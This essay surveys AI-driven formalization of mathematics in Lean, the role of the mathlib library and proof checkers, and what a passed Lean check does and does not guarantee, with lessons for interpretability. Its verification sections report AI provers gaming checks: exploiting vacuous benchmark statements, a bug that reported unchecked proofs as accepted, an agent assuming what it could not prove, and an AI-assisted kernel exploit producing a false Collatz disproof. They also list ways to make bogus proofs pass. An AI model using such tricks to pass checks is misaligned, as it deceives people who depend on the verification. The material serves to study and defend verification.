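People played quite different parts in these projects. Ilin wrote no code, but spent about 50 hours supervising, checked the final statement and rejected the shortcuts. For Grothendieck vanishing, people wrote the statement by hand and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. On the Poincaré project, mathematicians also supplied arguments when agents got stuck. The Fermat agents needed the least help. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and usually checked that each was true before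 any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones.

The unit-distance case shows how quickly this changed. Within a week of hearing about the counterexample, Buzzard received a formalization from the company Logical Intelligence, but it assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes over 100 pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing, written by OpenAI's model Sol under his direction. The code, which is public in plby's *Erdos90*, includes hard theorems from global class field theory. Buzzard says that formalizing them had seemed a fantasy in 2025.

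Anthropic has not said how much the Fermat proof cost. At the $75 per million output tokens that Ilin used for the plasma estimate, six billion tokens would cost $450,000. Reading cost more than six times as much as writing in Ilin's project, and a similar ratio here would bring the total to a few million dollars. This is a very rough guess, because it applies another model's prices and a different project's ratio of reading to writing costs to an internal research model. Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years for a human-led formalization of the theorem, wondered in Xena's *FLT* (2026) whether Anthropic had spent more than that.

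Ordinary research papers are far cheaper to formalize. LeanMarathon's three runs cost between $189 and $624 each at API prices. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* gives a basic set of prompts that, according to Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, works for any paper under 150 pages whose background is in mathlib. They needed special workflows for this in February and March 2026, but by November these were largely unnecessary. People still need to learn to read Lean statements, but that is much easier than writing proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough. Some new results now come with their formalization from the start. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note in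 November 2026 and published the formal proof, a 17-million-line Lean archive, the same day.

### Why it works in mathematics

Autoformalization is easier because mathematicians already write nearly rigorous texts. They leave out steps that an expert should be able to fill in. Buzzard's impression is that the Fermat formalization faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds no new mathematics.

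The steps a written proof omits can take a lot of code to formalize. Morgan and Tian mention in an opening footnote that the spaces they study can be given a smooth structure, and formalizing that fact and its supporting theory takes about 650,000 lines. The proof is in the literature, so the difficulty is the amount of work. Agents had more trouble when the argument itself had a gap. For one curvature estimate, the available theorem applied only to complete spaces, and the agents made progress after a mathematician identified the missing local argument and pointed them to sources for it.

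The concepts used in a proof must also be defined in the target language, and somebody has to write any definitions that are missing. In late 2025, a mathematician with no experience of Lean used AI to formalize part of the proof in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025) in about a day. The formalization was only partial because the necessary algebraic geometry, including the moduli spaces in the title, was apparently not yet in Lean. Agents have since become much better at building missing theory, as the unit-distance and Poincaré projects show.

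AI agents have been worse at choosing definitions. Ilin and Nugent's agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and the expert reviewer judged 61 of them poor. One had a long name referring to cohomology and filtered colimits, but it had nothing to do with either and duplicated a definition in mathlib. After the review, the agent made nearly every specific change requested, yet its definitions did not noticeably improve. This was in spring 2026, and Taylor reports that code quality has improved dramatically since February, so newer agents may do better. The poor definitions couldn't affect the theorem's meaning, because its statement used only definitions from mathlib.

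Ilin and Nugent explain the uneven response by differences in feedback. When asked to generalize a particular theorem, the agent has a clear test of success and can keep trying until Lean accepts the new version. It has no such test when asked to design a useful set of basic facts about cohomology. In response to that request, it produced a file of almost 800 lines, adding another specialized lemma whenever a later proof needed one.

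### What an interpretability paper would offer

An interpretability paper would meet these conditions only in part. Mathlib has real numbers, matrices and exponentials, so an agent could already define the paper's neural network in Lean. If the agent then tried to prove a fact about the network's arithmetic, Lean's error messages would be as exact as they are for proofs about even numbers.

The first difficulty is formalizing the paper's main claim. Suppose the researchers ablate two attention heads, see accuracy fall sharply, and conclude that the heads carry out the task. The steps a mathematician leaves out of a proof are usually in another book, but no book contains the steps from this measurement to this conclusion. An agent told to formalize the argument anyway would probably assume whatever it couldn't prove, as Claude Code did with the plasma theorem.

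The agent would also have to write formal definitions of "represents" and "carries out the task", because Mathlib has neither. Writing definitions is the part of the job that agents have done worst. Comparator could not help with the audit, because there would be no trusted statement to compare the result with.

Experimental feedback is much less exact than a compiler error. The circuit that retained −4.2% of a model's preference for the right name had clearly failed, but the number alone doesn't show whether the cause was the wrong components, an unsuitable ablation method or a bug in the code. An agent could try changing each of these until the score improved, but that wouldn't necessarily mean it had found a better explanation.

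## How much of AI's success in mathematics is due to the library?

An AI system can train on the proofs in a formal library, look up theorems to cite in a new proof, and submit the new proof to the checker and learn from the result. The systems behind many of the best-known results of 2025 and 2026 seem to have found their proofs in ordinary language, so the library may not deserve much of the credit, even though AI became very good at mathematics in the same years that mathlib grew large. For interpretability, it matters which of the three uses helped, because a collection of explanations to train on would be much easier to build than a checker.

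### Training data and lemmas

*LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) extracted 98,734 theorems and their proofs from mathlib and trained a small language model on them. At each step of a proof, the model receives what remains to be proved and suggests the next command. About 59% of the commands in these proofs cite at least one earlier theorem or definition, so the model also needs information about which ones are available.

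To prove that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n, a prover can start from the definition. If n isn't zero, the definition turns gcd(n, n) into gcd(n mod n, n), where n mod n is the remainder on dividing n by itself. The prover then needs the lemma `mod_self`, which states that this remainder is 0, and another lemma for gcd(0, n) = n. A model that hasn't memorized the name `mod_self` must find it among tens of thousands of other lemmas.

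Yang and colleagues trained a second model, the retriever, to do this. It converts the current goal s and each lemma p into lists of numbers, f(s) and f(p), and ranks the lemmas by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(s,p) = \frac{f(s)\cdot f(p)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert\,\lVert f(p)\rVert}.$$

Training pushes this number towards 1 for the lemmas a person cited at that point and towards 0 for others. The retriever considers only lemmas accessible from the current file, which cuts the average number of candidates from about 130,000 to 33,000. The prover then receives the goal followed by the 100 best matches, or as many as fit.

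The provers had ten minutes for each test theorem. Mathlib contains many nearly identical theorems with the same proof, which a model can prove from memory. Yang and colleagues therefore added a harder test in which every proof used at least one lemma that no training proof had used.

| Prover | Ordinary test | Test with unfamiliar lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a mathlib command without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
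| GPT-4, without extra training | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Small model trained on mathlib | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Small model trained on mathlib, with retrieval | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Training on mathlib seems to have made the larger difference. The small model easily beat GPT-4, even though GPT-4's training data from the internet may have included some of the test proofs. Retrieval added only three or four percentage points, partly because the retriever wasn't very good. Its top ten results included 38% of the lemmas people had cited, and 28% on the harder test.

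These figures understate how much the lemmas help, because every prover had a library to work with. Even the model without retrieval could cite any lemma whose name it remembered, so the experiment compared looking lemmas up with remembering them.

Provers of this kind are now outdated, and current agents search mathlib's files themselves, as Ilin's agent did for the plasma theorem. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the toolkit that can also train a model by rewarding it for complete proofs, the method AlphaProof is known for.

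### The checker as a reward

Mathlib is small compared with the mathematics on the internet. Google DeepMind explained in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that the shortage of human-written formal proofs had held back machine learning in formal languages. Its system AlphaProof got around the shortage by producing its own proofs and training on those that Lean accepted.

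The first step was to get enough problems, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million of them from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the AlphaProof paper in *Nature*, gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, which suggests that the model translated many problems in several ways. Mistranslations did little harm because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement, and AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement.

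The search for a proof resembles a chess program's search for a good move, and AlphaProof uses AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a command such as `rw`. The language model suggests moves, Lean carries them out and returns the new position, and the search continues from the most promising ones. A position with nothing left to prove is a win. For weeks, AlphaProof repeatedly searched for proofs and trained the model on those that Lean accepted, which made the model better at suggesting moves for harder problems.

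No group of people could have replaced Lean in this loop. If each attempt took a minute to check, one person would need about 150 years without a break to check one attempt at each of the 80 million statements. People would also make mistakes, and the model would learn from them.

An exact checker makes even rare successes useful. Suppose a model can prove a certain theorem in 1% of its attempts. If it tries 500 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

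$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%,$$

and Lean will identify the successful ones. Without a checker, one would have about 5 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, many of which might look just as convincing.

The tool that connects a model to Lean also has to relay the verdict correctly. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier tool rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs because it set up their environment incorrectly. A model trained with that tool would have received no reward for about a fifth of its correct proofs. Their own tool, LeanDojo, reduced the error rate to 1.4%.

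AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while some of the AI solutions took up to three days. In that time AlphaProof ran its training loop on variations of a problem until it could solve the original.

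Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and mathlib, saying AlphaProof "wouldn't have been possible" without them. This seems to be literally true, since Lean supplied the reward and mathlib supplied the definitions of the objects in the problems, such as prime numbers and polynomials.

### Gold medals without Lean

A year later, this approach no longer looked necessary for Olympiad problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that several AI models solved five of the six problems in July 2025. One was a general-purpose reasoning model that scored 35 out of 42, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*. It did not use Lean or any other tools and had about as much time as the students, according to a summary in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. Google DeepMind had already tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language on the 2024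 problems and called its results promising.

Reasoning in ordinary language soon worked for research too, with people checking the proofs. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a well-known optimization method always settles on the best value. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but Ryu checked them and put the correct parts into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version of the problem after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ryu was in a sense doing Lean's job, much more slowly, but he could also tell when a failed proof contained a good idea.

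The May 2026 counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture needed less human help. It came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. A group of mathematicians checked the argument, and the Lean version with no unproved assumptions came later.

### Proofs first, Lean afterwards

By August 2026, formalization had become a routine last step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal model found ten new results. The tokens needed would have cost about $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalized each argument in Lean.

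The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, has the clearest timeline. An OpenAI model proved it on 18 October 2026 and the Lean version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The dates show that a complete argument existed before a complete formal proof did, though the model may have tried some steps in Lean along the way.

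The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October are stronger evidence because there are so many of them. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. If the model had worked as AlphaProof does, every proof it found would have been formal from the start, but OpenAI published no Lean code for more than half of the manuscripts.

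Some companies still begin with Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes Axiom's system, AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there. People then write the explanation for human readers. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that AxiomProver had sometimes solved an open research problem on its own in roughly 24 hours. Searching for proofs in Lean therefore works for research too, but the largest batch of new results so far seems to have come from a model that did most of its searching in ordinary language.

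Lean did help people decide which of these results to believe. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. A sign error caused the withdrawals, so they reflect nearly a single mistake and prove little statistically, but Lean catches that kind of mistake.

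The checker mattered more for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that they can, with a written proof and a Lean version. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct, and they credit Lean with a key role in that confidence. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a closely related result because its Lean verification hadn't finished (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a rush in November to run the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis through a new checker.

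All this checking relies on somebody having written the right definitions. One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that it has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines, by Leech and colleagues' count, because mathlib already defines the function. The central claim amounts to this:

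```lean
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (hs : 7 / 8 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0 := by
  sorry
```

Here `ℂ` is the type of complex numbers and `s.re` is the real part of s. An expert can read this in a minute. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code that aren't in mathlib, according to Xena. Somebody would have to check those lines first.

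### What the labs have not disclosed

The order of events shows how models found particular proofs, but little about how they learned to find them. Mathlib is public, so any model trained on a large part of the world's public code has probably been trained on it. The model behind the August results formalized its own arguments, so it had learned a good deal of Lean. OpenAI may have rewarded it for Lean proofs during training, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, and some of what it learned may have carried over to proofs in ordinary language. A general-purpose model can still train on Lean along with everything else. OpenAI's Olympiad model could also have trained on Lean beforehand, even though it had no access to Lean during the contest.

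Lean may have contributed almost nothing. When a problem has a short answer, a program can reward the model automatically by comparing its answer with the known one, without any formal proof. This doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can be rewarded for reaching the right answer by a wrong argument, but it may be enough to teach good habits that carry over to full proofs.

The October release does little to settle the question. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, one without any Lean code or Lean rewards, and compare how well they prove new theorems in ordinary language. No such comparison of frontier models appears to be public.

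### Which use mattered most

The evidence is strongest that exact proof checking contributed to AI's success. AlphaProof couldn't have learned without it, and far fewer people would believe the Navier–Stokes result if it had only a written proof. This also supports mathlib's role, because its definitions let the checker work on statements that mathematicians care about.

Library lemmas matter a great deal for formal proofs. Taylor, who formalizes his own papers, uses Lean mainly because mathlib already contains so much. A model that reasons in ordinary language needs these lemmas less, because it can cite the literature. The lemmas also have to be usable. Avigad and colleagues recount that after Math Inc overtook a group of mathematicians' sphere-packing project, the mathematicians tried to clean up the company's code, then found it easier to throw it away and write their own, with plenty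 of help from AI.

The case for formal proofs as training data is the weakest, at least for current systems. They clearly helped the small provers of 2023, but nobody outside the labs knows how much they help a frontier model.

The library probably wasn't the main cause of AI's success in mathematics. The 2025 Olympiad results and the sequence of events in 2026 suggest that general improvements in reasoning helped models find proofs more than the library did, while Lean let people trust proofs they had no time to read. The library could still become more important. Avigad and colleagues imagine AI systems that write formal proofs as they work and use Lean to discard wrong ideas early, which would need a much larger library than mathlib.

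For interpretability, this suggests that a large collection of explanations in a common format would achieve little by itself. A way to check them automatically would be much more useful. Interpretability may need automatic checking more than mathematics did, because models could learn mathematics from a huge literature of mostly correct proofs and many problems with known answers, and interpretability has little of either.

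The check would have to be very accurate, however. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 explanations of how a network does something, and 5 are correct. A test that accepts every correct explanation and only 2% of the wrong ones would still let through about 10 wrong explanations along with the 5 correct ones. If the system then trained on everything that passed, about two thirds of its training examples would reward it for fooling the test.

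## What does a passed Lean check guarantee?

When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, with every term taken exactly as defined. This is a very strong guarantee about the code, but the kernel cannot check whether the code expresses the claim in a paper.

Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets one treat related objects as equal, the way 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection known to have one. Mathematicians routinely use all three, mostly without noticing.

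If this logic contained a contradiction, Lean could prove anything. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives some reason to trust the logic. In 1997 Benjamin Werner translated ordinary set theory into a logic closely related to Lean's. He also translated a version of that logic back into set theory, with the extra assumption that certain very large sets exist. Mario Carneiro has since described Lean's own logic in terms of set theory. The logic is therefore about as safe as the rest of mathematics, and the errors that occur in practice are in the formal statements and the software.

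### Five proofs that 2 + 2 = 5

Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents six tiny Lean files that build successfully but shouldn't be believed. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth appears to prove that 1 is prime.

| What the file does | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Adds an axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 | Listing the axioms |
| Writes `sorry` where the proof should be | The build warning, or listing the axioms |
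| Switches off the kernel's check | Replaying the stored proof |
| Uses a number system that contains only 0 | Reading the statement |
| Redefines + so that it adds an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Defines "prime" without excluding 1 | Reading the definition |

The first file amounts to this:

```lean
axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := bad

#print axioms surprise
```

Lean accepts it because anyone may add an axiom. The last line makes Lean list every axiom that `surprise` depends on, including `bad`. A `sorry` also appears there, as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a lemma the theorem uses only indirectly. This matters because Lean's editor puts blue check marks next to a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if the lemmas it cites have gaps.

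The third file uses a debugging option that stores a theorem without sending it through the kernel. The list of axioms is then empty, so inspecting it doesn't reveal the skipped check. A separate program can catch this by replaying the stored proof through a kernel, which rejects it.

No program can catch the remaining three, because their theorems are true. One of them is essentially:

```lean
theorem surprise : (2 : Fin 1) + 2 = 5 := by decide
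```

`Fin 1` is the type of natural numbers below 1, with arithmetic modulo 1. Its only number is 0, so "2" and "5" both mean 0. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, both correctly accepted the proof.

### When the statement misses its target

Mistakes that are obvious in a statement like 2 + 2 = 5 are easy to miss in a harder theorem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers, and on several variants of those sets. The checks produced 4,833 findings across about 10,000 problems. Many of these may be harmless or duplicates, but 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

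One contest problem was about repeating sequences. Its formal version was meant to make N the smallest period by assuming that no number below N is a period. But every sequence "repeats" after 0 steps, so no positive N satisfies the assumption, and the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. A prover can prove such a theorem almost immediately and get credit for solving the original problem.

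The mistakes to look for depend on the kind of claim. A general theorem may have a hypothesis that is too strict, which makes the proof easier, while a claim that something exists may rely on a definition that is too loose.

Sometimes the Lean code correctly states a theorem other than the paper's main one. In a November post on Xena, Buzzard looks at 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and finds that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard has no particular reason to doubt the results. Still, someone who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

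Buzzard therefore recommends four questions for any AI-generated proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the standard axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. Even compiling the code can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem quickly used up the memory on Buzzard's machine, and Anthropic had to lend him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

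*The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The kernels were by far the most reliable part of the process.

The remedy is a human audit like the one on the Poincaré project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes another audit for a result in quantum complexity theory. Language models wrote all the code, but the project's team and an author of the original paper read the main statement and everything it depended on, down to Lean's built-in concepts.

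Even when the Lean statement is perfect, a passed check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. An AI system that gets stuck while formalizing an argument can prove the theorem another way, and Lean will accept the result. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't make the theorem less true, but the written argument could contain an error, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or adapt it. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But this result concerns the worst possible texts, so it has little bearing on whether an expert can read a nine-line statement correctly.

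### Proofs from untrusted sources

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An AI system rewarded for each accepted proof can learn any trick that gets a proof accepted. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had never accepted the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved this bug.

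The check marks in the editor can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem, a few lines long, with blue check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in the function that extracts pieces of text, not a fault in the kernel's rules.

Comparator, the program that confirms that a proof matches a given statement, is the recommended defence. Its documentation, *Comparator*, describes how it works. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. Somebody else supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then

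1. builds both files in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't tamper with the rest of the computer;
2. exports the results to a plain format;
3. checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in both files;
4. checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms; and
5. replays the proof in Lean's kernel, and optionally in nanoda as well.

The third step would stop a solution that redefined +. The procedure works only if the challenge file is correct and nobody has compiled the solution beforehand, since compiling it could have secretly altered the challenge.

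There is one loophole. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, and leaves the answer for the solver to fill in:

```lean
def Answer : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

A solver can define `Answer` to be `RiemannHypothesis` itself. The theorem then states that the hypothesis is true if and only if it is true, and Comparator accepts the proof. Comparator's developers therefore insist that a person or another program check every such answer.

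### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is a program too, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

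The file contained no `sorry`. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. That proof depended on no axioms and passed a replay in the official checker. Comparator was also vulnerable, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

De Moura (2026) explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. In Lean, one defines a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because this definition mentions lists of trees, the kernel generates a helper type to deal with them. Some types take an argument that none of their members use. When the kernel generated a helper type from one of these, it dropped the unused argument without checking it. An attacker could hide a meaningless expression in that argument and use it to prove `False`, Lean's name for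 a proposition that has no proof. Anything follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel. The exploit bypassed that check through metaprogramming, in this case code that runs inside Lean and passes a definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan identified the bug three days after Kumar's file appeared, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

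More worryingly, the false disproof also passed nanoda. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel had missed, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the hidden expression through. An up-to-date copy would have rejected it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared storing proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. But within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, and de Moura reports that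 nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one the system found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, though, so Paulson may still be right about published false proofs.

Paulson's other criticism is harder to answer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for types like the trees above. Isabelle's kernel has no such rules, so it couldn't have had a bug like Lean's. Isabelle constructs these types outside its kernel from a few basic principles, which is tedious, but a mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction.

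Lean's developers have responded by adding kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced version 4.35.0 in October. This version comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. One is con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO. Claude also proved that con-leche never accepts a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so there is also a Rust version, con-ron, which uses a different compiler.

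An extra kernel adds more assurance the more it differs from the others. One of the four, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because that part of its design was copied from the official kernel. Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds, but the present method of exporting and rechecking whole projects doesn't scale to the largest ones. The biggest has more than 50 million lines, and nobody is going to read the proofs in projects that large.

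For ordinary mathematical work, kernel bugs are probably a smaller danger than wrong statements, since it is easy to leave out a hypothesis. The Collatz exploit required unusual code and bugs in two programs, and the developers fixed the Lean bug within days.

### A question of Grothendieck

A result from July 2026 involves all of these checks. It is a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, which extends a basic fact about groups. A group is a collection of things that one can multiply and invert, such as the rotations of a square. In a group with n elements, multiplying n copies of any element g together gives the identity, written gⁿ = 1. For example, a square has four rotations, and repeating any of them four times returns the square to its starting position.

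A group scheme is, roughly, a group defined by equations. The solutions of x⁴ = 1 are an example, because the product of two solutions is again a solution. The equation has two solutions in the real numbers (1 and −1), four in the complex numbers, and eight in the integers modulo 16, where every odd number is a solution. But the group scheme has order 4 in each case. Replacing x⁴ by 1 reduces every polynomial in x to the form r₀ + r₁x + r₂x² + r₃x³, and the order is the number of free coefficients in that form.

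The order of a group scheme needn't equal its number of solutions, so the fact about ordinary groups isn't enough. For the eight solutions modulo 16, it gives only g⁸ = 1. Here g⁴ = 1 is true anyway, because it is the defining equation. Grothendieck asked whether gⁿ = 1 for every solution g of every group scheme of order n, under standard technical conditions. When this holds for a group scheme, mathematicians say that n "kills" it.

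Mathlib can express this through Hopf algebras. A Hopf algebra A plays the part of the polynomials above, and it comes with a map Δ that encodes how to multiply solutions. A solution in a number system B is a map g from A to B that respects addition and multiplication, and the product of two solutions g and h is

$$(gh)(a) = \sum_i g(a_i)\,h(a_i'), \quad\text{where}\quad \Delta(a) = \sum_i a_i \otimes a_i'.$$

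For x⁴ = 1, the map sends x to x ⊗ x, so (gh)(x) = g(x)h(x), which is ordinary multiplication. A counterexample of order 4 consists of a Hopf algebra A of rank 4, a number system B and a solution g for which g⁴ is not the identity.

OpenAI's model Sol found one. Buzzard writes on Xena that he received a 12-page proof on 11 July and replied that he wouldn't read AI-generated informal mathematics. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had formalized the whole argument in 1,076 lines of Lean.

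Buzzard skimmed the file to make sure it contained only theorems, since Lean code can also delete files, and then compiled it on a laptop. The whole check took under five minutes and showed that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it claimed a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled. Buzzard then knew that a group scheme of order 4 not killed by 4 exists.

The quick check worked because `HopfAlgebra` was mathlib's own definition, which human reviewers had approved long before anyone wanted this result. If the file had defined its own version and left out the rule that (gh)k = g(hk), a "counterexample" would have been much easier to find, and Buzzard would have had to notice the omission. Checking that the file contained only theorems also turned out to be a sensible precaution, because the Collatz exploit, which became public two weeks later, needed metaprogramming,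 which a file of plain theorems doesn't contain.

### How much is left to read

Without Lean, a careful reader would have had to follow all 12 pages. With Lean but no library, the reader could have skipped the proof but would still have needed to check the file's own definitions of rings, modules and Hopf algebras. Mathlib already contains those definitions, so the reader only had to check the statement.

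How much a person has to read to audit a theorem depends on its statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández et al., 2026) describes a project of about 35,600 lines that proves two main theorems. The classical one is that the Fourier series of a continuous periodic function converges to the function at almost every point. A mathematician can check that statement quickly, because mathlib already has the integrals and limits it needs. The other theorem, a recent generalization, takes far longer to audit because its statement requires several new definitions, each with a list of conditions.

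The classification of finite simple groups relies on definitions that are missing from mathlib. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups there, and he thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

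A passed check is evidence that the definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad and let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, and only a reader would notice the mistake.

Some mathematicians object to relying on certificates at all. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls believing them basically an appeal to authority, because mathematicians know that a theorem is true only after they have convinced themselves of it. This is a fair point about understanding, since no certificate explains why a theorem holds. It is a weaker objection to trusting the result, because anyone with a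 large enough computer can rerun the check, and most authorities can't be checked that way. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on formalizing results in engineering, suggests using the time that machine checking saves to judge whether a result is significant and its proof insightful.

Readers can save that time only if they trust the definitions. People trust Mathlib's definitions because they have been reviewed and used for years. Interpretability has few agreed definitions, so each formal claim about a network would at first need an audit more like the one still needed for the sporadic groups.

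## Which claims about neural networks can be stated formally?

The interpretability claim "One attention head cannot compute XOR" is about an architecture, since it covers every possible choice of weights. "These two heads complete repeated names" is about one trained network, and "This feature represents deception" ties part of a network to a human concept. The claim about XOR is ordinary mathematics and can be stated in Lean now. The claim about the two heads can be made exact with some effort. The claim about deception is much harder to state exactly, but it is the sort of claim people most want from interpretability.

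### Theorems about architectures

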